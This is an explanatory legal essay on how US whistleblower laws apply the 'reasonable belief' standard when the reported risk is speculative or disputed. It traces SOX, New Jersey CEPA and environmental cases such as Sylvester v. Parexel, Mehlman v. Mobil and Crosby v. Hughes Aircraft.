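# Reasonable belief in whistleblower law when the reported risk is speculative and contested

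## What the reasonable-belief standard asks of a whistleblower

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. The United States has no single whistleblower statute. Congress has put anti-retaliation clauses into many separate laws, including those on securities fraud, nuclear power, clean air, aviation and railroads, and the states have added their own. A difficulty common to all these laws is that a worker who reports something may be wrong.

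Most whistleblower laws protect a worker who was mistaken if she had a reasonable belief, meaning that she really held the belief and a reasonable person in the same position could have held it. This standard is fairly easy to apply to a forged document, but harder to apply when the worker warns of something that has not happened yet and competent colleagues think it never will. Courts and agencies have faced that problem in disputes over drugs, chemicals, software, reactors and airlines, and legislators have since written or proposed versions of the standard for people who work on artificial intelligence.

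### Where the belief fits in a retaliation case

Much of the American case law comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX), which Congress passed after Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud. SOX forbids public companies to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud. An employee first complains to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Labor Department. Either side can then ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Appeals go to the department's Administrative Review Board (ARB, or "the Board"), which hears many kinds of federal whistleblower cases. The Board's decisions can be appealed to a regional federal appeals court, or circuit.

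Under the Second Circuit's decision in *Schaefer v. United States Dep't of Labor* (2024), an employee has to prove that four things are each more likely than not: she engaged in protected activity, meaning a report or other act for which the law forbids retaliation; her employer knew of it; the employer then took some unfavorable action against her, such as dismissal; and the protected activity was a contributing factor in that action.

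The "contributing factor" standard is a low bar, met by anything that affected the employer's decision, alone or with other factors. In *Murray v. UBS* (2024), the Supreme Court kept it low by holding unanimously that an employee need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate. Trevor Murray, a strategist at the bank UBS, lost his job in a round of layoffs five to six months after he complained of pressure to "skew his research" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). *SOCTUS Makes It Harder for Employers to Defend Against Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*, from the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, predicted that the ruling would send more cases to juries. Litigation over Murray's own verdict continued after the ruling.

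Once the employee has proved all this, the employer can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. This is a heavier burden than the employee's. The employer failed to meet it in *McMullen v. Figeac Aero*, a case included in the Department of Labor's *March 2020* (2020), a monthly digest of Board decisions. The general manager of an aircraft-parts plant in Wichita had told the parent company's chief executive that a sales vice-president had threatened a quality manager for refusing to falsify an inspection form. The company dismissed the general manager within days and argued that he was a poor performer anyway, but it had only its witnesses' uncorroborated word for this.

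Reasonable belief is part of the first of the four elements. An employee who fails to show that element loses, even if the employer openly fired her for the report. If she does show it, she may still lose on causation or on the employer's defense.

### The two halves of the test

The subjective half of the standard concerns what the employee sincerely believed when making the report. It rarely decides a case, but it can defeat the claim of an employee who complained to protect himself. The Labor Department's digest describes *Malmanger v. Air Evac* (2009), in which an employee raised problems that he knew the company had already fixed. The judge found that he did it to head off a bad performance review. A belief can also stop being reasonable when the employee learns more. In *Hindsman v. Delta Air Lines* (2010), the employee had thought that a passenger's portable oxygen device broke air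 safety rules. The Board held that she could no longer reasonably believe this once she had confirmed that the Federal Aviation Administration allowed the device.

Objective reasonableness is the harder of the standard's two parts. It requires that a reasonable person with the same facts, training and experience could have held the same belief. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, a guide to the nuclear industry's whistleblower law, states this test generously: "it must be possible" that a reasonable person in the employee's position would share the belief. An expert may have to meet a higher standard than a junior technician.

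Other formulations leave out "possible" and require that a reasonable person *would* believe it. Judges seldom remark on the difference, and it hardly matters in an ordinary fraud case, but it might matter a good deal where qualified people disagree about a risk. Two reasonable people can reach opposite conclusions and both meet a "could" standard, whereas "would", taken literally, suggests that only one conclusion is reasonable and the employee must have reached it. This is an inference from the wording, and none of the decisions discussed here depends on it.

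The standard protects reasonable mistakes because an employee usually sees only part of a problem, while the employer or a regulator has the means to investigate the rest. If she had to be right, she would have to complete the investigation herself before reporting the problem. In *Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners v. Department of Labor* (1993), a Clean Water Act case, the Third Circuit reasoned that protecting only complaints that survive later scrutiny would discourage employees from making them.

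Employers have an equally real interest in avoiding baseless accusations of fraud or danger, which cost money to investigate and can damage the people they name. An employer that later disciplines the accuser may also have to justify its decision at a hearing by clear and convincing evidence. In *Chris Ronnie v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit described its task as balancing the protection of employees from retaliation against the protection of employers from baseless allegations. Sincerity alone would not strike that balance, because people can sincerely believe baseless allegations.

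Not every statute has both parts, though, so the standard always depends first on the wording of the particular law. The federal railroad safety law protects reports made "in good faith", and iTiger's *US appeals court lowers bar for railroad whistleblowers* describes the Second Circuit's ruling in *Ziparo v. CSX* that a good-faith belief was enough.

### Sylvester v. Parexel

Most later discussion of the standard starts from the Administrative Review Board's decision in *Sylvester v. Parexel International LLC* (2011). Parexel tests drugs for their manufacturers and ran a research unit at a hospital in Baltimore. Theresa Neuschafer was a research nurse there, and Kathy Sylvester managed the department responsible for the case report forms. The administrative law judge had dismissed their claims before any hearing, so the Board took their account as true for the appeal.

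In March 2006, by that account, Neuschafer checked the charts of four people in a study for AstraZeneca and found that the times of their cognitive tests were missing. When she pointed this out, a colleague wrote in the current time. Neuschafer told the study's coordinator that staff were reporting false data, and the coordinator said it was "no big deal". Sylvester had watched the exchange and reported it too. In May she reported that the same colleague had falsified the times of blood samples in work for three manufacturers. Parexel dismissed Sylvester in June for not being "a team player", and Neuschafer in August because her personality did not fit in.

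Falsifying trial data is serious, but SOX protects reports of only six things: mail fraud, wire fraud, bank fraud, securities fraud, breaches of the securities regulator's rules, and breaches of federal law on fraud against shareholders. The two women had complained about clinical standards and had not mentioned shareholders. The judge held that their reports did not relate "definitively and specifically" to any of the listed laws. He also called the fraud allegations speculative until some authority took enforcement action, and counted it against the women that they worked in nursing and not as investment analysts.

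The full Board reversed him on every point. The phrase "definitively and specifically" came from nuclear cases, where courts had used it to interpret a vague catch-all clause that SOX does not contain. The Board itself had carried it over to SOX in 2006. Under SOX, the question is whether the employee reasonably believed that the conduct broke one of the listed laws. The lead opinion called the old formula an inappropriate test that judges often applied too strictly, and three of the four judges wrote separately to reject it more strongly.

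The Board judged whether the belief was objectively reasonable from the standpoint of someone with "the same training and experience" as the employee. This helped Sylvester and Neuschafer, who had offered evidence that Parexel itself taught its staff that falsifying clinical data violated Sarbanes-Oxley. The judge had called such evidence irrelevant. Under the Board's test it may be the best evidence, since it is hard to call an employee unreasonable for believing what her employer trained her to believe. The belief had to be reasonable, but the two did not have to explain their reasoning to management when they complained.

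An employee who reports a violation that has not yet happened is protected if she reasonably believes, based on facts known to her, that it "is likely to happen". This is the most useful part of the standard for speculative risks. In a separate opinion, Judge E. Cooper Brown used phrases from employment discrimination cases to explain which reports qualify. A report that a violation "was taking shape" or that "a plan was in motion" is protected, but "unsupported conjecture about hypothetical future events" is not.

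The Board also held that the employee need not prove the elements of fraud, or even approximate them. A plaintiff in a securities fraud case must show, among other things, that a false statement was material, that the speaker acted knowingly (with "scienter"), that investors relied on the statement and that they lost money. A nurse who sees a colleague invent a time on a chart knows none of these things. The Board reasoned that SOX is meant partly to stop fraud in its earliest stages, before some of those elements exist. It left open that a complaint might be too trivial to be protected.

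Later citations of *Sylvester* tend to omit the decision's limits. The Board found that Sylvester and Neuschafer had alleged enough to deserve a hearing and sent the case back, without finding that their belief was reasonable. The case also involved no disagreement about science. The Board did quote, with approval, a judge's view that where "reasonable minds could disagree" about whether a belief was reasonable, the question needs a hearing. It seems fair to infer that a serious division of opinion among experts in a field would itself be evidence that either side's belief was reasonable, but *Sylvester* does not say so.

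### How the appeals courts have treated it

The Third, Sixth and Eighth Circuits followed *Sylvester*. Other circuits have been more cautious, mainly about the elements of fraud. Before *Sylvester*, the First Circuit had ruled that an employee's theory of shareholder fraud must at least approximate those elements, and the Fifth and Ninth had ruled similarly. The Fourth Circuit applied such a requirement in *Northrop Grumman v. Department of Labor* (2019), overturning the Labor Department's decision in an employee's favor and ordering her complaint dismissed. The Second and Eleventh Circuits consider all the circumstances, including the elements of fraud.

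*Ronnie*, the Eleventh Circuit case, shows what that middle position means in practice. Christian Ronnie, a senior financial analyst at Office Depot, calculated "Sales Lift", an estimate of how much business moved to a nearby store when the company closed another. He found that the calculation mixed two different sets of sales data. His supervisors agreed that the discrepancy was significant and told him several times to find its cause. In April 2016 they dismissed him for failing to do so. Ronnie argued that the company had manipulated the figures and had given him the assignment to stall. The court called this "mere speculation" because managers who openly and repeatedly asked for the cause of an error did not seem to be hiding it, and because Ronnie had testified that he was not saying the company had used the wrong data intentionally.

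Everyone accepted that the error was real, but the inference from error to deceit lacked support. Similarly, warnings about future harm often draw a contested conclusion from a solid observation, and *Ronnie* suggests that a court may examine that inference quite closely.

In June 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* ended *Chevron* deference, which, according to OCWR's *Loper Bright in Action* (2025), required courts to defer to an agency's interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Third Circuit had relied on *Chevron* when it followed *Sylvester*. The Sixth had relied on a weaker doctrine, *Skidmore*, under which a court gives an agency's view as much weight as its reasoning merits. According to Mondaq's *Post Loper Bright Courts Differ on How to Handle Skidmore*, some courts now use *Skidmore* in place of *Chevron*, while others have largely disclaimed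 it. *Loper Bright* left the holdings of older *Chevron* cases intact, so the Third Circuit's precedent stands. A circuit that has not yet chosen a standard would now have to find *Sylvester*'s reasoning persuasive before adopting it.

The two-part test itself looks secure so far. The Second Circuit applied it in *Schaefer*, four months after *Loper Bright*, without mentioning that ruling. Two bank employees had reported that contractors were paying kickbacks for permission to strip copper and other materials from the bank's properties. They argued that the Board had defined bank fraud too narrowly. The court declined to decide that question because the judge, after a ten-day hearing, had found no credible evidence that the scheme existed, which was enough to make their belief unreasonable. The order is not precedential, so it is modest evidence of how the court would handle a direct challenge.

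Trial courts still disagree over the elements of fraud, as two rulings reported in April 2026 show. A federal court in Illinois held a broker's belief in shareholder fraud unreasonable because the sum was immaterial, as Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026) reports. That ruling is hard to reconcile with *Sylvester*. In California, a court sent a production engineer's claim to trial although he admitted that he had never explicitly reported "fraud" and his complaints were largely technical disagreements. National Law Review's *SOX Whistleblower Claim Survives Summary Judgment Despite No Explicit Allegation of Fraud* (2026) describes the complaints' link to investors as tangential. The Board still reads protected activity broadly. In *Gloss v. Tata Chemicals* (June 2026), it confirmed that concerns an employee raises in the course of ordinary duties may qualify, according to National Law Review's *ARB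 Potentially Expands SOX Coverage for Private Companies* (2026).

### The lower limit: Evans v. EPA

The Board also described the limits of protection in its 2020 decision in *Evans v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Evans was a union steward at the agency's radiation laboratory, where the EPA had made emergency response duty compulsory for staff. He thought that sending unwilling and undertrained people to emergencies would create health and safety risks, and he said so in a letter to the head of the agency and again in a performance appraisal. In 2006 colleagues accused him of threatening to shoot people at work, which he denied. The EPA suspended him for seven days and in 2007 removed him from his post after a long absence.

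An administrative law judge ruled for Evans and awarded him one dollar, but the Board reversed. It held that a "profoundly misguided" or "insufficiently informed" opinion does not pass the objective half of the test. The judge had described alarming ways in which badly trained responders could make an emergency worse. The Department of Labor quotes the Board as saying that these scenarios required "assumptions and speculation about what could transpire and not what is likely to".

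In *Passaic Valley*, the Third Circuit upheld protection for good-faith complaints even where the employee "may have been" profoundly misguided or insufficiently informed. The Senate report on SOX cited the case for the meaning of reasonable belief, and Judge Brown quoted the words approvingly in *Sylvester*. Nine years later, the Board called that language an incorrect interpretation of the standard. The two positions can be partly reconciled if the Third Circuit meant complaints that look misguided after an investigation and the Board meant complaints that were uninformed when the employee made them, but neither said so. The Board cannot overrule a federal appeals court, so an employee with a Clean Water Act claim in the Third Circuit can still cite *Passaic Valley*.

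*Evans* is also a weak basis for a general rule about risk. Morgan Lewis' *Whistleblower Complaint Dismissed Based on Employer’s Reasonable Steps to Ensure Employee Safety* (2020), written by a firm that advises the nuclear industry, presents it chiefly as a decision about workplace threats. Much of Evans's letter concerned harassment and unfair treatment. The Board also found that his complaints about training did not describe violations of the environmental laws he was suing under, and that finding would probably have defeated his claim however likely the harm was.

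### A broken rule, a danger, and the odds

Part of Evans's trouble was that he described a danger, but the Board read the statutes at issue as requiring a perceived violation. A report of a danger alleges that people may be harmed, whether or not anyone has violated, or will violate, a law, a rule or a binding commitment. SOX covers only reports of violations, but under the nuclear law, OSHA instructs its investigators that a reasonable belief in either a violation or a hazardous condition is enough.

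Two aviation cases show the difference between believing that something breaks the rules and believing that it is unsafe. In *Hindsman*, the regulator's permission defeated the claim because the employee believed that the rules forbade the oxygen device. The Department of Labor's *USDOL/OALJ Reporter* describes a pilot who declined to fly an aircraft with a faulty power-assist system on its passenger door. The rules allowed the aircraft to fly in that state, but the pilot's concern was the safety of the door. The Board upheld a finding that the pilot reasonably thought the aircraft unsafe, and it agreed that the employer's reassurances had not made the concern unreasonable.

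An employee who believes something is dangerous also holds a belief about how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, and one belief can be reasonable when the other is not. *Initial Decision* (2022), a ruling in a federal employee's case, repeats a comparison from the legislative history of the law that protects government staff. An EPA employee's general criticism that the agency does too little for the environment would not qualify for protection, but an allegation by a nuclear regulator's engineer that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate would. The engineer need not point to any accident. Presumably the allegation counts because it identifies a particular fault with grave consequences, though statutes and courts differ on how probable those consequences must be.

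A hypothetical variation on *Sylvester* shows how the three beliefs differ. Suppose that every time on Neuschafer's charts had been correct, and she had instead reported that the drug seemed to be harming the patients' memory. No one would have falsified anything, so she would have little basis for a SOX claim. She might have a stronger claim under a law that covers dangers, but the company's doctors could answer that four patients prove nothing, and they might be right. A court would then have to decide what a research nurse could reasonably conclude from four patients, and how likely the injury had to be for the law to protect her report.

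## A drug researcher and a toxicologist: Pierce v. Ortho and Mehlman v. Mobil

A doctor at a New Jersey drug company faced a similar difficulty when she objected to a drug that no patient in the company's trials had yet taken. She lost in the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp.* (1980) because the judges saw her objection as one side of a medical disagreement. In *Mehlman v. Mobil* (1998), the same court upheld a verdict of just under $7 million for a toxicologist who had objected to the benzene in his employer's gasoline. New Jersey had passed a whistleblower statute with a reasonable-belief clause between the two cases, but the statute explains only part of the difference in results.

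### Saccharin in a children's medicine

Grace Pierce, a physician, joined Ortho Pharmaceutical in 1971 and by 1973 directed its research on therapeutic drugs. In the spring of 1975 she was the only medical doctor on a team developing loperamide, a liquid treatment for diarrhea in infants, children and elderly people. The proposed formula contained saccharin, an artificial sweetener that some researchers suspected of causing cancer. It had the same concentration of saccharin as the loperamide sold in Europe, but the team agreed it was unsuitable for the United States. Ortho might have developed a version with less saccharin in about three months.

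The majority opinion gives no figure for the drug's saccharin content. Justice Pashman, the only dissenter, put it at 44 times the concentration permitted in 12 ounces of soda and called the evidence for this undisputed. He used the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) soft-drink limits from when the two sides were gathering evidence for the lawsuit, so the comparison may not hold for 1975.

By March 28 everyone on the team except Pierce had decided to go ahead with the original formula, apparently on a directive from the marketing division. Ortho would continue its laboratory work and file an investigational new drug application, which a company needs before it can test a drug on people. The application must include the results of animal studies and a plan for the human ones, and the FDA then has 30 days to withhold approval. Ortho had not yet filed the application when Pierce objected,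 in an April memorandum and then at a May meeting with her supervisor, Samuel Pasquale. She told him that continuing would violate her interpretation of the Hippocratic oath. He took her off the project. In June she concluded that the company was demoting her and resigned.

Pierce never said that the drug was dangerous. When a lawyer asked her under oath whether using saccharin was unsafe in her medical opinion, she answered, "No. I didn't know." She said that the question was one of potential harm and that it was controversial. She also accepted that Pasquale was entitled to his own opinion.

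### A difference of medical opinion

Pierce had no fixed-term contract, so she was an employee at will. Under the common law (law made by judges through their decisions), an employer could dismiss such an employee for any reason or none. The trial judge gave Ortho summary judgment (a decision without a trial) on that ground. The Appellate Division, the state's intermediate appeals court, reversed the decision because it wanted a full hearing before anyone decided whether New Jersey should make an exception to the rule.

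The New Jersey Supreme Court created an exception to at-will employment that let an employee sue if her dismissal was "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy", but held by six votes to one that Pierce did not qualify. The mandate could come from legislation, regulations, judicial decisions and, in some instances, a professional code of ethics. The court assumed in Pierce's favor that she lost her job only because of the loperamide dispute, so her claim depended on whether she had identified such a mandate.

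Pierce had relied on the Hippocratic oath, in which a doctor promises to treat patients for their good and never to do harm. The court found the oath too general to prohibit research that involved no tests on people and could not lead to any without government approval. Preparing an application for that approval would harm nobody. The majority wrote that the case would have been "far different" if the FDA had refused permission and Ortho had insisted on human tests anyway.

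Pierce's candor about the science also counted against her. Her lawyer conceded at oral argument that she did not intend to offer expert testimony on the dangers of the formula, so her case rested entirely on the existence of a controversy. The majority held that no public policy forbids research on drugs that may be controversial but could benefit people, particularly when the FDA must approve the next stage. It added that courts "should not preempt determination of debatable questions" about drug safety unless the research violates a clear mandate. It warned that "chaos would result" if one doctor's conscience could determine whether a project continued.

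This reasoning does not quite answer a claim for damages over a lost job. Judges are poorly placed to decide whether saccharin is safe, and a company does need someone to make the final decision about its research. But a court can compensate a doctor for her dismissal without ruling on saccharin, and the company can go on developing the drug without her. Pashman pointed out that Ortho had reassigned staff and carried on, so Pierce had never had a veto and was not asking for one.

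Pashman also thought clear mandates were easy to find. He cited the Declaration of Helsinki, the American Medical Association's guidelines on clinical research, the Nuremberg Code, and a state law under which a doctor could lose her license for gross malpractice. The majority replied that Pierce had not relied on any of them. Pashman considered this unfair, since the court had only just created the rule that required her to do so. He also doubted that FDA review was much of a safeguard when nobody knew whether the agency would hear of the safer formula.

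The main weakness in Pashman's argument is that most of the provisions he quoted concern experiments on human beings, and Ortho needed at least one more government decision before it could begin those. Pashman asked whether Pierce should have waited until "the first infant was placed before her". The majority denied that a doctor must wait until the harm is imminent, but it never explained how early she may object.

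*Pierce* is weaker authority on reasonable belief than it may look. Pierce brought a common-law claim, which had no reasonable-belief clause, so the court did not need to decide whether a reasonable doctor could have shared her concern. She would have lost even if the court had decided that point in her favor. Pashman's sources came closer to the modern test. The Nuremberg Code requires a scientist to stop an experiment if he has probable cause to believe, in good faith and using careful judgment, that it is likely to injure the subject. Those conditions roughly match what later statutes mean by subjective belief and objective reasonableness.

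In 1981, the US National Toxicology Program listed saccharin as a substance reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans, based on animal studies. The program removed it from the list in 2000, after research indicated that the way saccharin caused bladder tumors in rats did not apply to people. Under a reasonable-belief test, a court would consider only the evidence available to Pierce in 1975. If later findings counted, her belief would have become reasonable in 1981 and unreasonable in 2000, even though what she knew in 1975 had not changed. In any case, her actual belief, that saccharin's safety was in dispute, was correct.

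### Benzene in Japanese gasoline

Myron Mehlman was Mobil's director of toxicology and managed its environmental health laboratory. He had written about 200 articles and books and been president of the American College of Toxicology. According to the New Jersey Supreme Court's opinion in *Mehlman v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1998), he spoke in Tokyo on September 27, 1989, to managers of Mobil's Japanese subsidiary about the health hazards of gasoline. One of his slides listed the benzene content of regular gasoline sold in Japan as 2.5 to 3.5 percent. By his account, the subsidiary's technical manager, Takashi Tsunemori, interrupted to say that the company's own figure was 5.7 or 5.8 percent.

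Benzene can cause leukemia. Mehlman told the managers that the benzene level was much too dangerous. Tsunemori answered that changing the old refinery would cost several hundred million dollars. Mehlman replied, "You reduce it or do not sell it."

Mehlman returned home on October 6. The next morning his supervisor put him on indefinite special assignment and barred him from his laboratory, and in November Mobil dismissed him. The company accused him of using its staff, mail and money to help his wife's publishing business. He admitted using some Mobil resources but said a previous supervisor had approved it. The executives who removed him testified that they had not known about his remarks in Tokyo.

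Mobil also disputed the percentage. Tsunemori denied giving Mehlman the higher figure and testified that gasoline from the three refineries supplying the company had contained 2.1, 2.9 and 4.5 percent benzene that summer. Under cross-examination, he acknowledged that the average for November and December was 4.9 percent.

After a ten-day trial, the jury awarded Mehlman $3,440,300 in compensation and $3.5 million in punitive damages. The trial judge set aside the whistleblower verdict because he saw no clear mandate of public policy against selling such gasoline in Japan. The Appellate Division restored it, and the Supreme Court affirmed four to two. Justice Pollock, who had written the *Pierce* opinion, voted with the majority, while Justice Handler, who had joined that opinion, dissented.

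No Japanese law or regulation expressly prohibited gasoline with 5 percent benzene in September 1989. The court relied chiefly on a guideline limiting benzene to less than 5 percent, which the Japanese Petroleum Association had adopted in late 1987 or early 1988. The association was an industry body, and Mobil's subsidiary was a member. Mobil's own witnesses had told the jury about the guideline, and Mobil's lawyer had explained to the judge that no member would violate a voluntary guideline. The court concluded that in practice the guideline had much the same effect as government regulation.

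The court supported this with several other rules, none of which directly governed the sale of gasoline in Japan. Japan had limited benzene in public drinking water since 1974, and Mobil did not answer Mehlman's evidence that high-benzene gasoline would contaminate the water. An American consumer-safety regulation required a poison label on products containing 5 percent benzene or more, although Mobil pointed out that the regulation excluded gasoline. Another American rule limited workers' exposure to benzene.

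### What the 1986 statute changed

Mehlman sued under the Conscientious Employee Protection Act (CEPA), which New Jersey passed in 1986. The current text, *Retaliatory action prohibited* (New Jersey Revised Statutes, 2023), protects an employee who objects to, or refuses to take part in, a practice that he "reasonably believes" is unlawful, fraudulent or criminal, or conflicts with a "clear mandate of public policy" on public health, safety, welfare or the environment. The legislature took the idea of a clear mandate from *Pierce* and added the reasonable-belief clause.

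Under *Pierce*, an employee who refused an order was protected if obeying would have *required* a violation of public policy. If she had misunderstood what the company was doing, she had no claim. CEPA protects an employee who had good grounds for his belief, even if he was wrong. In *Mehlman*, the New Jersey Supreme Court stated the test in two parts. The employee must have an objectively reasonable belief that the activity is illegal, fraudulent or harmful to the public, and there must be a "substantial likelihood" that it conflicts with a law, a code of ethics or another recognized source of public policy. He need not have that source in mind when he objects. In *Abbamont v. Piscataway* (1994), the court had already protected a teacher who complained about poor ventilation in a school metal shop, although nothing showed that he knew of the ventilation rules.

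One can infer from this test that CEPA would have protected Mehlman even if the gasoline had contained only 4.5 percent benzene, as long as the technical manager had in fact told him 5.7 or 5.8 percent, because his mistake about the facts would have been reasonable. The court did not have to decide that point.

Under CEPA, however, an employee's reasonable belief that a clear mandate exists is not enough. The judge decides whether one exists, as a question of law. Under the majority opinion in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *James Hitesman v. Bridgeway, Inc* (2014), the judge first determines whether there is a "substantial nexus", or close connection, between the employer's conduct and an identified law or public policy. If there is, the jury then considers whether the employee really believed that the conduct violated that law or policy, and whether that belief was reasonable. Despite its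 wording, the clause about public health therefore works more like protection for reports of a violation than for reports of a danger.

Justice O'Hern's dissent in *Mehlman* accused the majority of confusing these two questions. He agreed that an employee may be mistaken about whether his employer broke a policy, but he found no clear public policy against Mobil's conduct. He argued that a private trade association's guideline might bind Mobil without being public policy. Gasoline with up to 5 percent benzene was sold in the United States until the early 1990s. In his view, there was at best an "emerging" policy in 1989, and Mehlman, "just like Doctor Pierce", had disagreed with conduct that no clear policy then prohibited.

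O'Hern also objected to the majority's hindsight. The court had cited Japan's 1991 ban on gasoline with more than 5 percent benzene, and later American and European limits, as confirming that the product was hazardous. His objection seems fair. A court should not count later benzene rules in Mehlman's favor if the reassuring research on saccharin should not count against Pierce. The rules may show that Mehlman was right about the hazard, but they could not have been the basis for his belief or for a 1989 policy. The majority did not need them, because it had enough earlier evidence.

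### Statute, science or standard

*Hitesman* is a useful comparison because the employee sued under the same statute and lost. James Hitesman was a nurse and shift supervisor at a nursing home with about 145 patients. In January 2008 he noticed respiratory and stomach symptoms spreading among patients and staff. He testified that he had learned of fifty cases, but the nursing director said that staff had seen no common pattern. He complained to management, then to local, county and state health officials, and finally gave partly redacted records to a television station. The home dismissed him for contacting the media and disclosing the records.

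A jury found his belief objectively reasonable but awarded him nothing. The New Jersey Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a ruling that his claim failed. He had relied on the American Nursing Association's code of ethics, an employee handbook and a statement of patients' rights. The code told nurses to report poor care, but it contained no infection-control standard that a jury could use to judge the home. The Appellate Division had called the dispute a "difference of opinion", much as the court had described Pierce's quarrel with Pasquale.

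The statute alone therefore cannot explain Mehlman's success. Employees who could point to a rule also had some chance under the common law. In *Kalman v. Grand Union* (1982), decided before CEPA, the Appellate Division let a pharmacist sue after he refused to close a pharmacy on July 4, because state law and his profession's code supported him. Kalman and Mehlman could each point to a standard for the employer's conduct, and their claims survived. Pierce's common-law claim and Hitesman's CEPA claim failed without one.

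That comparison rests on only a few cases, and in two of them the standard was missing partly because nobody had put it forward. Pierce did not cite the Declaration of Helsinki. Hitesman mentioned federal infection-control precautions in his testimony but never put the documents in evidence, though Justice Albin, dissenting, thought the testimony sufficient. New Jersey also had its own infection-control rules for nursing homes. Both cases might have ended differently if the claims had been better prepared.

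The standard is harder to separate from the strength of the science. Mobil offered no evidence that gasoline with more than 5 percent benzene was safe, and the majority described the guideline as confirming "a broad scientific consensus", so *Mehlman* was not a case about contested science. Nobody knows how the court would have ruled if Mobil had called a respected toxicologist to testify that 5.8 percent was harmless. The guideline would still have existed, but the court relied on all the evidence together, so its decision would have had less support.

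The court's language supports both broad and narrow readings of the law. Its test requires only a reasonable belief that the activity is harmful. But a few lines later in the same opinion, the court said the law protects employees who object to conduct they reasonably believe to be unlawful or "indisputably dangerous", and it repeated those words in *Hitesman*. Read strictly, they would exclude almost any risk over which experts disagree, unless the conduct also broke a rule. The court has also said that a "controversial" or "unsettled" public policy is not a clear mandate. Although this refers to the policy rather than the science behind it, policy is seldom settled while the science is still disputed.

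The outside standard best explains the four results. Strong science seems to have helped Mehlman mainly because an industry had already used it to set a numerical limit. The closest thing to such a limit in *Pierce* was the FDA's limit on saccharin in soda, which the majority did not mention. That limit did not apply to drugs, but the court in *Mehlman* gave some weight to the American poison-label rule even though it apparently did not apply to gasoline. Mehlman could also point to his employer's own documents, including a 1977 Mobil memorandum that called benzene toxic and a possible carcinogen, as the nurses in *Sylvester v. Parexel* could point to their training.

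### When experts inside a company disagree

"Difference of opinion" is a poor test of which reports deserve protection, since an employer that agreed with the whistleblower would usually have no reason to dismiss him. In *Mehlman*, the managers in Tokyo and their toxicologist also disagreed. In the New Jersey cases, courts mostly use the phrase for disputes in which they have found no outside standard, and it adds little to that finding. The two sides may also disagree about how serious an admitted problem is, as in the nuclear case *Sanders v. Energy Northwest*.

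New Jersey has since strengthened the position of some medical employees. The New Jersey Assembly Health Committee's *Statement to Assembly, No. 1071* (1997) describes an amendment to CEPA for licensed health professionals who reasonably believe that improper patient care violates the law or their code of ethics. The amendment would have given Pierce a firmer basis for citing medical ethics, but perhaps not a claim, because it covers care by an employer that is a health care provider, and a drug manufacturer may not be one.

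The New Jersey Supreme Court considered a dispute closer to Pierce's in *Joel S. Lippman, M.D. v. Ethicon, Inc. and Johnson & Johnson, Inc* (2015). Lippman was chief medical officer of Ethicon, which made surgical devices, and he sat on internal boards that reviewed their safety. He repeatedly argued that products should be kept off the market, recalled or studied further. Colleagues resisted, but the company often followed his advice. In spring 2006 it recalled a product that he considered dangerous, and in May it dismissed him, citing a relationship with an employee in a department he oversaw.

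In *Lippman v. Ethicon, Inc.* (2013), Ethicon argued before the Appellate Division that a company does not violate CEPA by disagreeing with an employee's opinion about safety, or even by disregarding it. That is surely correct, but Lippman sued over his dismissal. Ethicon also cited *Pierce* and warned that companies would be unable to remove safety staff who made mistaken or overcautious judgments. The New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that CEPA protects employees whose ordinary job is to raise such concerns, and that they need not exhaust every internal channel first.

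Unlike Pierce, Lippman had alleged that selling the products violated federal and state law, including the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act. The court sent his case back without deciding whether his belief was reasonable. Disagreement from other qualified people on the boards did not defeat his claim at that stage.

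## A feared software fault: Crosby v. Hughes Aircraft

Lippman's warnings concerned surgical devices that already existed or were close to sale. In *Crosby v. Hughes Aircraft Co.*, which the Secretary of Labor decided in August 1993, an employee feared a bug in a computer program that nobody had begun to write. The Secretary ruled that the employee's complaints were not protected activity because linking the bug to a violation of environmental law required the employee to assume too much.

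The facts here come from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest*, which covers the case in a few sentences. It mentions a planned program and a gas detector, but not Crosby's job, the gas, or what he thought would go wrong with the code. The department's *Whistleblower Decisions*, a list of rulings, shows that an administrative law judge issued a recommended decision in August 1986 and that the Secretary of Labor issued the final one seven years later. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in an unpublished decision in April 1995.

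### From a bug to a violation

Crosby relied on the Clean Air Act, the Toxic Substances Control Act and CERCLA, the federal law on releases of hazardous substances. None of them regulates the quality of software. He therefore needed a reasonable belief that Hughes was violating one of these laws or was about to. According to the digest, he made assumptions about the probability of a bug and about its "after effects". The digest does not list them, but a plausible reconstruction has four steps:

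1. Hughes writes the program, and a bug survives the testing.
2. Someone installs the program in a gas detector.
3. The bug makes the detector miss a leak of hazardous gas.
4. The gas escapes in a way that one of the three laws forbids.

Each step could easily have failed. Hughes might have dropped the project or found the bug in testing. The bug might have affected only the display, the detector might never have encountered a leak, and any leak might have been too small to break the law. The Secretary found the assumptions "too numerous and too speculative" for Crosby to have reasonably perceived that a violation was coming.

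An employee who has seen the earlier steps happen may still have a reasonable belief about the last one. Three months after *Crosby*, in *Du Jardin v. Morrison Knudsen*, an employer argued that its smokestack had released far less dioxin than CERCLA's one-pound reporting threshold. There had been a release, though, and the administrative law judge refused to dismiss the claim because the employee, even if wrong about the amount, could reasonably have believed that a violation was taking place.

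### Systems already in use

The Secretary contrasted Crosby's complaint with two earlier ones. In *Guttman v. Passaic Valley Sewerage Commissioners* (1992), which the Third Circuit affirmed in the *Passaic Valley* decision, Guttman ran a laboratory that analyzed water samples. Customers collected the samples themselves, and the sewerage authority used them to calculate the customers' bills. As a condition of federal funding, each customer had to pay a proportionate share of the treatment costs. Guttman knew the sampling method from experience and reported over several years that the system did not meet this requirement. In *Dysert v. Westinghouse* (1991), an engineer was testing instruments installed at a nuclear plant when he complained about them to his employer.

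Both men complained about systems already in use, and the U.S. Department of Labor's digest describes their beliefs as having an "experiential basis". Crosby had no existing program to examine and did not base his fear on the program's use in a specific device.

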